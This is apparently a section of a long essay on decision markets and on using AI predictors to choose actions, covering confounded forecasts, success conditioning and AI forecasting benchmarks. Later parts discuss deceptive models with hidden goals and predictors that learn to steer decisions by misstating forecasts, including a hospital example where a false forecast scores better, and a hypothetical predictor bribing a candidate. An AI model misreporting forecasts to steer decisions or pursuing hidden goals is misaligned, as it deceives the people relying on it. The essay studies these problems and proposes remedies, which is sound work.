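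The conditions are often events that forecasters don't control, such as the result of an election. A good record on these questions is evidence that people can estimate conditional probabilities, but the questions don't test their estimates of causal effects.

Markets on randomised experiments avoid this problem. The blogger niplav opened Manifold markets on the results of planned self-experiments with treatments including vitamin D and the Pomodoro method (working in short timed sessions). Random assignment decided when niplav used each treatment, so traders were betting on its causal effect, at least for one person.

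niplav and Claude+ (2024), in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, scored the two markets whose experiments niplav completed. Both earned a logarithmic score of about −0.33, which is the score for giving a 72 per cent chance to the correct result. A 50 per cent forecast would have scored −0.69. This sounds encouraging, but someone who tossed a coin to choose a side in each experiment, and always gave that side a 72 per cent chance, would do as well one time in four.

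niplav's post converts the two scores into 0.868 bits of evidence for futarchy in its text and 0.836 in its title. Either figure would almost double the odds. niplav admits to choosing the statistical assumptions partly to get a positive number, so the result is best read as a joke. The method is more promising. Someone with twenty cheap treatments to try could open a market on each, then run the trials that look most useful, plus a few chosen at random.

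Tumbles, a Manifold user, played the site's traders in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, Tumbles chose a move, sent it privately to a trusted third person and posted a coded version of it. For each of the three possible moves, traders then bet on whether their side would win the match if it played that move. The move with the highest price at the deadline became the traders' move. Bets on the other two were refunded, while bets on the chosen move stayed open until the match was over.

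Manifold won 4–3, even though Tumbles was allowed to bet until 12 hours before each deadline and could have used those bets to mislead the other bettors. The victory proves very little, because a player who picks moves at random has an even chance of winning such a match. It mainly shows that a group of strangers can make a series of binding decisions this way without the procedure failing. Bolton Bailey's coin market, also on Manifold, was more informative because its traders knew the true odds.

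### Why organisations rarely follow prices

The markets at all three firms did at least as well as the experts, yet Hanson notes that the firms later dropped them, so poor accuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason they were dropped. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that a firm should worry less about whether the forecasts will be good than about whether its managers will like the effects of letting everyone see the forecasts.

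Senior managers at four companies reportedly closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which could not be named, became a famous failure. A manager whose project is going badly may prefer that nobody measures its prospects until the results are known. Managers may also know about the trouble already and fear that a low price will discourage the staff.

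Four unnamed cases can't show how often managers close a market after a bad forecast, since nobody has counted the managers who saw one and left the market open. The Google executive responded to a bad forecast by changing the plan. But the incentive to close a market is plausible. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by a group of forecasters, suggests that markets could reduce the influence of persuasive people who have no record of being right, and some of those people will be deciding whether to have a market.

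Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. If a market's price indicates that an important project is failing, that price may be inside information. A listed company might then have to stop employees from trading its shares or tell investors about the problem early. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Hanson considers insider trading law a substantial barrier to wider use of prediction markets.

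The forecasts may also be less useful than they seem. Samotsvety argues that better information has very little value on its own. If Ford's sales forecasts improve by 14 per cent but the company orders the same number of parts, it gains nothing. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure the benefit at Google by choosing at random which goals would have a market, then checking whether the company met those goals more often. They gave up because Google had too few suitable goals for them to detect an effect of any plausible size.

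Thin trading is a weaker explanation for poor calibration than it first appears. Koch's markets averaged only nine trades each, compared with about 125 for Ford's feature markets, but were the best calibrated of the three firms' markets. Koch used a program that always quoted a price, and Koch's traders made more than 200 trades each, mostly on public events whose results they soon saw. A firm deciding whether to close a factory has few of these advantages. It may be able to tell only a few people about the plan, it makes such decisions too rarely for them to learn from their mistakes, and it will refund their bets if the factory stays open.

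## Learning conditional forecasts from data with an AI model

A firm that can't find enough traders for a decision market could train a model on its own records instead. Given a description of the situation and a proposed action, the model forecasts the result. Nobody has to tie up money, and comparing a thousand actions takes little more work than comparing two. But the model learns from what happened after people chose each action, often for reasons that the records leave out.

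In a hypothetical chain of shops, managers decide each week whether to cut prices. Demand is weak in half of all weeks and strong in the other half. At full price, a shop sells 60 units in a weak week and 100 in a strong one, and a price cut always adds 10. The managers can tell which kind of week is coming, and they cut prices in 80 per cent of weak weeks and 10 per cent of strong ones. The records contain only prices and sales.

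| | Price cut | No cut |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all weeks that are weak, with this choice | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all weeks that are strong, with this choice | 5% | 45% |
| Sales in weak and strong weeks | 70 and 110 | 60 and 100 |
| Model's forecast | 74.4 | 92.7 |
| Average sales if someone imposes the choice every week | 90 | 80 |

The forecasts of 74.4 and 92.7 are correct for weeks when the managers make the choice, so the model would pass any test on records held out of training. Ten million more weeks of the same records would give the same two averages.

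Suppose the chain hands the decision to a planner, a program that picks the price with the higher forecast. The planner never cuts prices, and average sales fall from 84.5 under the managers to 80. Retraining the model on the new weeks corrects only one of the two forecasts. The forecast for full price falls from 92.7 towards 80, because the planner charges full price in weak weeks too. The forecast for a cut stays at 74.4, because no shop is cutting prices any more.

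The planner would have discovered a larger effect. If a price cut added 20 units, the forecast for a cut would be 84.4. The planner would charge full price at first, but once the full-price forecast fell below 84.4, it would try a cut, and the new sales figures would correct the model. Overrated actions also get corrected, because the planner takes them and the results correct their forecasts. The errors that last are those that make good actions look worse than what the planner already does.

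### Recorded reasons and random weeks

The error disappears if the records include everything that affected both the managers' choices and sales. A model given the type of week forecasts 70 with a cut and 60 without one in weak weeks, and 110 with a cut and 100 without one in strong weeks.

A good but imperfect record may not be enough. Suppose the chain also records advance orders, which indicate the right type of week 90 per cent of the time, while the managers still know the type for certain. The model's forecasts become:

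| | Price cut | No cut |
|---|---|---|
| Advance orders look weak | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Advance orders look strong | 91.2 | 99.0 |

The planner would still never cut prices. When orders looked weak and a manager charged full price anyway, the manager often knew the week would be strong.

The other remedy is to set the price by coin flip in some weeks. Average sales in those weeks are 90 with a cut and 80 without, because what the managers know doesn't affect the price. As with bets on random decisions, the model has to count these weeks separately. If 5 per cent of weeks are set by coin flip and the model trains on all weeks together, its forecasts move only to 75.3 with a cut and 92.1 without.

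About 60 coin-flip weeks would barely be enough to distinguish an effect of 10 units from no effect. One shop that flips a coin in 5 per cent of weeks would need more than twenty years to collect them. A hundred shops would need about three months, provided their weak weeks don't coincide. Rarer trials take much longer, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. If the chain tried a drastic action in one shop-week out of 10,000, a hundred shops would take nearly sixty years to try it thirty times.

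In theory, dividing scores by the probability of the chosen action makes traders honest. The same method also works for learning programs. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates several programs that each see a few balls from two urns and take turns revising a forecast. When actions are chosen randomly and scores are weighted this way, the programs learn as efficiently as a single program that sees all the balls.

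### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

A language model is a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a record from the items before it. It can also act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this way of acting can fail even when the model has learned its records perfectly.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always contained the prize in the records.

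This problem closely resembles the price-cut error, though Ortega and colleagues treat the two separately. In both cases, a forecast that is right when informed people choose the action becomes wrong when someone uninformed chooses it. A sequence model can compound the error by basing its later choices on the false conclusion.

Suppose there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model starts with a 20 per cent chance that each machine is the best, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The chance that machine 3 is the best should fall to about 8 per cent. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies the odds by six, and the loss only divides them by three. The estimated chance rises to 33 per cent, and each further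 loss on machine 3 doubles the odds again.

Ortega and colleagues ran this game for twenty rounds, three times with each program. The program that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a bad machine in two of its three runs, while the one that learned only from the payouts found the best machine every time.

The remedy is to mark the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is the outcome, the right forecast is

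P(o given do(a)) = Σ P(o given θ and a) × P(θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. The action doesn't change P(θ), so the chance of a prize is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, or one half. This calculation requires a model of the hidden fact and how it affects both the expert and the outcome.

The fault disappears if the model can see the hidden fact, and shrinks if its other observations nearly reveal it. Training can also remove the fault. After the model makes a choice, an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's choice, but its own choice stays in the history, so it learns that its past choices are not clues to the hidden fact. Old records can't replace the expert, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a choice they never made. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from such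 records alone an open problem.

A model can also learn from its own choices and their results, as long as the training data include its failures. If the data include only runs in which the model found the prize, every choice will again seem to guarantee the prize.

### Crediting luck to the action

Training only on successes is nevertheless common. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes it as now a core part of how developers train language models after the initial stage. In return conditioning, a related method, a model predicts which action would have come before a stated high score, then takes that action. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021).

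Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that appear equally often in the training data. One always earns 1 point. Another is a gamble that earns 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. The third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1 point, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A model asked for 1 point copies those proportions, so it averages

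2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

No amount of data helps, because the runs in which the gamble failed are not among those the model copies.

Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably reach a target this way only if knowing that a run hit the target gives no extra information about how the world responded to the actions. This condition holds when the same actions always have the same results, as in many of the games and simulated robot tasks used as benchmarks. When it doesn't hold, they suggest grouping runs by what the agent did and replacing each run's score with its group's average. In the gambling example, every run in which the agent gambled would then score −2.5.

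They trained a neural network to form such groups. At its best setting, it scored 1.0 in the gambling task, the maximum, while ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02. In Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, it scored 0.99 and return conditioning scored 0.80. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups may contain information about luck, in which case the problem returns.

Russo's results are more favourable to copying successful runs. If each run either succeeds or fails, and a model copies the actions of successful runs in exactly the right proportions, its success rate can't fall, but it may barely rise. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the data contain equal numbers of each, the model will choose the better one 50.5 per cent of the time, and its success rate will rise from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

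The guarantee doesn't hold for every target score. Russo imagines 100 actions with scores between 0 and 1. One reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 but often scoring near 0 or 1. Counting only scores above a fairly high threshold helps the model find the reliable action. But a typical volatile action scores above 0.99 about 6 per cent of the time and the reliable one only about 1.5 per cent, so a threshold of 0.99 favours the worse actions.

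The records must also include whatever the original decision makers based their choices on. In the shops, all weeks with sales of at least 100 are strong weeks, and managers cut prices in only 10 per cent of them. A program that copied the managers' choices in those weeks without data on demand would cut prices at random in one week out of ten. Sales would then average 81 units, fewer than the managers' 84.5.

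### How accurate AI forecasters have become

On ordinary questions about future events, AI systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots, on questions that nobody can yet answer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season:

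| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, a bot was leading in August and AI held five of the top ten places.

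ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasts, but the institute agrees that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, since both teams answer the same questions at the same time.

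Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the market price, but a firm asking about its own plans will seldom have one to show the model.

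### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

An AI system that forecasts single events well may still do worse on conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully process the "if". In November 2026, the staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

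One check doesn't require waiting for any outcome. Whatever A and B are, a model's forecasts should satisfy

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a model assigns a 40 per cent chance to a price war, and a 30 per cent chance to a rival going bankrupt given a price war, it should assign a 12 per cent chance to both happening.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested simpler rules than this one. They separately asked each question of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The chances it gave to an event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent, but its average squared error corresponds to a total about 22 percentage points too high or too low. For lists of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the error was about 47 points. A planner that asks about each action separately could therefore get inconsistent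 answers. De Neufville writes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which may be true within a single answer.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced the inconsistencies by 83 to 90 per cent and the squared error by 9 per cent. When they instead simply asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts 4 per cent less accurate.

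Even a model that passed every check could give bad advice about actions. The price-cut model is consistent, because managers cut prices in 45 per cent of weeks and 0.45 × 74.4 + 0.55 × 92.7 = 84.5, the shops' average sales. Its forecasts are also accurate, so it would get full marks on a benchmark that scored conditional forecasts against what happened after people made their own choices.

Language models have an advantage over the price-cut model because their training data includes people's explanations of their choices and reports of randomised trials. A model trained on reports of the vitamin D trials, for example, need not rely on the observed death rates. But there may be no trial of a new policy at a particular firm.

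Alexander asked whether one could simply tell a model to answer the causal question. The institute's staff were not enthusiastic, but suggested asking for many conditional forecasts that also specify other facts, such as whether the economy was already weak. Epidemiologists use this method to compare like with like. AI can handle the many combinations more easily than human forecasters can, but someone still has to name the right facts, and in the shops example a fairly good record of demand was not enough. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

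The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure its effect directly. They can also compare a model's accuracy on ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game. A game is simpler than an economy, so the results will be more useful for understanding how accuracy differs between the three kinds of question than for estimating accuracy in real decisions.

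Randomised experiments could provide the same test in the real world. Models would have to make their forecasts before the results came out, because they can't reliably ignore what they have read. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models were told to pretend that they didn't know an outcome, and their errors differed by 52 per cent from those of models that didn't know it. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid this problem by using questions about the future, but most of their questions are about what will happen, not what a randomly assigned action would change. The most useful experiments would be those where the observed difference is far from the true effect, as with vitamin D, because a model that confused the two would be clearly wrong.

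## Letting an AI predictor's highest forecast choose the action

Suppose a firm uses a model that does well on such tests to choose next year's marketing plan. Someone lists 100 plans, the model forecasts the firm's profit under each, and the firm adopts the plan with the highest forecast. This is a decision market with one forecaster, no bets and the max rule.

### Why a predictor might be safer than an agent

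An agent here is a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. Many AI researchers worry that training could give a capable agent a goal its developers did not intend. A predictor only answers questions, so people can decide what to do with the answers.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that accurate prediction is also an easier goal to train. Their main concern is a deceptive model, which has some other goal and performs well in training only because doing so serves that goal later. They compare how much information a model needs for each goal, beyond its knowledge of the world. A model that aims to satisfy human preferences must store those preferences, or where to find them in its knowledge. A hidden goal could be simpler, and training may favour simple solutions. But predicting the next item in a record is about as simple as any hidden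 goal, so a deceptive model would no longer have the advantage of simplicity. A predictor also needs a rule for which data it is predicting in unfamiliar situations, and they accept that this rule could be complicated enough to weaken the argument.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a predictor called Scientist AI. One part would generate causal theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The design has three main protections against hidden goals. The model trains on fixed data, so nothing it causes in the world can improve its training score. It keeps no memory between questions. Each question has a single correct probability, so the model cannot choose an answer for its effects.

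Our firm's scheme weakens two of these protections. If the firm retrains the model on the results of its plans, the data are no longer fixed. A question about a plan the firm would never adopt also may not have a single correct answer because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, any forecast satisfies the training objective when the condition has zero probability.

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer to ask a predictor what human researchers would write about a problem. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help scientists, check actions that agents propose, and support research on safer AI. Neither group recommends simply adopting the plan with the highest forecast.

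### When training rewards steering

Training a model on old records doesn't reward it for steering decisions, because its forecasts had no effect on those records. But Hubinger and colleagues note that this training doesn't make the model ignore its influence either, since the records contain no cases where its forecast could have changed the result. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

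If the model also learns from decisions that its own forecasts caused, it can face the problem Othman and Sandholm found with human experts. Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding which patients get extra care. One group has a 90 per cent risk of death without it and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast and gives extra care when it is above 70 per cent, the forecast that scores best is exactly 70 per cent. The patients then get no extra care and 90 per cent of them die, which is closer to the forecast than 20 per cent would be.

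Asking for a forecast under each action seems to solve this, because the hospital can compare 90 with 20. But the model can still improve its expected quadratic score by lying about extra care:

| Forecast risk of death with care | Forecast risk without care | Hospital's choice | Actual risk | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 90% | Extra care | 20% | 0.68 |
| 95% | 90% | No extra care | 90% | 0.82 |

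Whether a model learns this lie depends on how it is trained. Ordinary fitting treats each past decision as given and moves the forecast towards the observed result, so it doesn't directly reward steering. Trial-and-error learning does reward steering if developers score the model on its total. Testing several models and keeping the one with the best record also favours steering, because the dishonest model would score 0.82 and the honest one 0.68.

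### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested this in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. The training updates accounted for how changes in the model's forecasts would affect the decision.

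Models trained this way became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Once the forecast for an action was badly wrong, the model scored better if the decision maker avoided that action, so training discouraged any correction that would make the action more attractive. Training the model on old records first made no major difference, which suggests that a safe start may not prevent this problem if the model later learns from decisions it influences.

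Every action in the experiment had some chance of being taken, but Hudson did not divide the scores by those chances, so the random choice did not give the predictor an incentive to be honest. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when training rewards steering. Hudson built that reward in deliberately, so we can learn little from it about how often ordinary training rewards steering.

As a remedy, Hudson proposes having two models compete, with each receiving its own score minus its rival's. If both hospital models are honest, each gets zero whatever the hospital does, so neither gains by steering its choice. If one claims that extra care leads to a 95 per cent risk of death, the hospital acts on the rival's more favourable forecast of 20 per cent, and the dishonest model's score is 1.125 lower than its rival's. In the experiments, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept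 rising when models competed this way.

Competition also helped models that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared it with removing the reward for steering. Competing versions of the same model, made slightly different by randomly switching off parts of it, unlearned steering faster and ended up more accurate than when the reward was removed. Competition between two identical copies worked no better than removing the reward.

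The proof assumes that the competing models have the same information. Suppose one hospital model has no information and always forecasts 50 per cent, which scores 0.5 whatever happens. If the hospital averages the forecasts, the informed model can again gain 0.14 by steering. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's less formal account, suggests using copies of one model, provided each copy treats only its own forecast as under its control. A copy that reasoned like an evidential decision theorist would expect the other copy's forecast to match its own, and therefore a score of zero for any forecast, so it would have no incentive to be honest. In a progress report on Manifund's *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, Hudson doubts that a general solution exists for models with private information, at least without unrealistic assumptions.

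### How the highest forecast selects errors

Honest and unbiased forecasts can still mislead a firm that acts on the highest one. Suppose each of the firm's 100 plans would actually earn $500,000, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. The highest forecast will then average about $751,000, because it belongs to the plan the model overestimated most. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Unlike decision selection bias, it doesn't require anyone to have private information.

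If all the plans are equally good, the firm is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice. Now suppose the plans' true profits also vary around $500,000, again with a standard deviation of $100,000. The averages for the plan with the highest forecast are:

| Number of plans | Forecast, if all plans are equally good | Forecast, if plans differ | Actual profit, if plans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
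| 10 | $654,000 | $718,000 | $609,000 |
| 100 | $751,000 | $855,000 | $677,000 |
| 1,000 | $824,000 | $958,000 | $729,000 |
| 10,000 | $885,000 | $1,045,000 | $772,000 |

A longer list does lead to a better plan, but the gap between forecast and profit grows from about $110,000 to about $270,000.

Shrinkage corrects the gap by moving every forecast towards the average. Here errors cause half of the variance in the forecasts, so the firm should halve each forecast's distance from $500,000. The highest forecast among 100 plans then falls from $855,000 to about $677,000, which is what that plan earns on average. The same plan still comes first, but if the firm's existing plan reliably earns $700,000, the firm should now keep the existing one.

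Shrinkage matters more when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose the model can forecast 10 familiar plans almost perfectly, but its errors for 100 novel plans have a standard deviation of $200,000. True profits vary as before. The best familiar plan earns $654,000 on average. The highest forecast for a novel plan averages about $1.06 million, but that plan earns only about $612,000 on average. Under the max rule, the firm will nearly always adopt a novel plan and, on average, earn less than if it had considered only the familiar plans.

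The firm could earn $654,000 by restricting the list to familiar plans, or about $660,000 by keeping all 110 plans and shrinking each forecast according to its reliability. But the second approach requires knowing how large the model's errors are, which is hardest for plans unlike any in its records.

### When predictor and rule together act like an agent

Even perfect forecasts would not fix a flawed outcome measure. Suppose a bank judges its plans by how many complaints it receives, and one plan is to remove the complaints phone number from its website. An accurate model forecasts hardly any complaints under that plan, so a bank following the max rule adopts it. The model does not have the goal of reducing complaints, but using it with the max rule leads to the same choice that an agent with that goal would make.

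Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a model that predicts what cameras will show. If people always take the action whose forecast shows the most happy faces, they may choose a world where everyone only looks happy on camera. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. They also warn that asking for plans could bring back an agent's risks, because the highest-rated plan may exploit a loophole in the safety rules.

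The usual defence is that people still write the list and can refuse the winner, which is a real difference from an agent that invents its own actions. Anyone reading a list of ten plans would probably notice the missing phone number. But the table above shows why a firm would be tempted to have a program write 10,000 plans, and nobody would read them all.

A short list of actions can leave details undecided, and the forecast can then influence those details. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A gloomy forecast could persuade them to choose a cheap dish, which would make the forecast accurate. A business plan described in one line leaves even more for the staff to decide after they have seen the forecast. Describing the actions in more detail solves this problem but makes the list longer. Hudson proves that competing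 models can find the best action on a long list by comparing one half with the other and repeating with the better half, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 plans. The proof assumes that the models have access to the true probabilities, so it doesn't show that the firm would avoid the optimiser's curse.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a second check, in which another copy of the predictor estimates the chance of harm and blocks anything too risky. How much this helps depends on how many plans the check has to screen. Suppose 1 per cent of plans are harmful, all of these score higher than the safe plans on the outcome measure, and the check has an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each one. With ten plans, the chance that the firm adopts a harmful one is about 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, the chance is 63 per cent, because the firm adopts a harmful plan if even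 one gets through.

### Which market remedies work for a model

Full-support randomisation is in some ways easier with a model than with traders. A program can pick the action at random and carry it out, so nobody has to trust a manager's promise to do so. The model also doesn't lose money when its score is multiplied by 100. But training then depends heavily on rare examples, and someone still has to take the bad actions that produce them. Hudson shows that using competing models reduces this problem. The decision maker can randomise among only the actions it finds acceptable, and honest prediction is still strictly best for each action that might be chosen. This result also assumes that the models share the same information.

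Instead of asking for forecasts, the firm could train the model to recommend plans and reward it with a share of the profit. That would remove the incentive to favour predictable plans but give up much of the reason for using a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues observe that rewarding forecasts for producing good outcomes amounts to building an agent. Under the max rule, the search for profit is at least confined to the listed plans, whereas a model rewarded for profit might also learn to influence the people who carry out the plan or report its results. Hudson mentions bribery and threats as examples.

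One advantage of rewarding the model for results is that people only have to judge what happened, which may be easier than comparing detailed forecasts of everything that could happen under each plan.

Proxies carry over best from decision markets to AI predictors. The firm can score the model on results that will come out whatever the firm decides, such as trials that other firms have already planned, so the model can't improve its score by steering the decision. The firm still needs a good proxy, and a model that forecasts trials honestly might behave differently when its forecasts determine a decision.

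Another possibility is to hide some forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking a model to predict a world in which a random number has led people to ignore its answer. A firm could similarly hide a random share of forecasts from its managers, let them decide as usual, and score the model only on those cases. The model could then no longer improve its score by steering decisions, but its forecasts would contain decision selection bias unless the firm made those decisions at random.

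### Programs as traders

A firm could also let several models trade in a decision market. Wang and Pfeiffer's programs learned well when the market chose between two urns at random. When the market instead always picked the urn with the best final forecast, the programs learned to manipulate each other and the choice, as the theory predicts, though the decisions were often surprisingly good. The experiment used only two urns and very simple programs, so it is weak evidence that manipulation by more capable traders would be equally harmless.

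Using several models can reduce the optimiser's curse if their errors differ. If the firm averages the forecasts of 25 models with independent errors, the highest forecast for 100 equally good plans falls from $751,000 to about $550,000. If the models' errors have a correlation of one half, the highest forecast falls only to about $681,000. Models trained on much the same text may well share many of their errors.

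Averaging works best when the models disagree, but Hudson's remedy needs rivals with the same beliefs. A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* suggested a way to have both in logical inductors, which are theoretical forecasting systems made of many small trading programs. Each trader would compete against a copy of itself, so the winnings within each pair would cancel, while different pairs could have different information. The forecasts for actions that nobody takes would still be left over from earlier trading, and nothing would correct them.

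Another reader asked what would happen if a predictor could do more than predict. If everyone expects Bob to win the presidency, a predictor could bet on Alice and then bribe Bob to drop out. Its rival would not have foreseen the bribe, so competition would reward the predictor that paid it. Hudson replied that, by default, predictive models can only predict. A trading agent with a bank account and access to email can do more.
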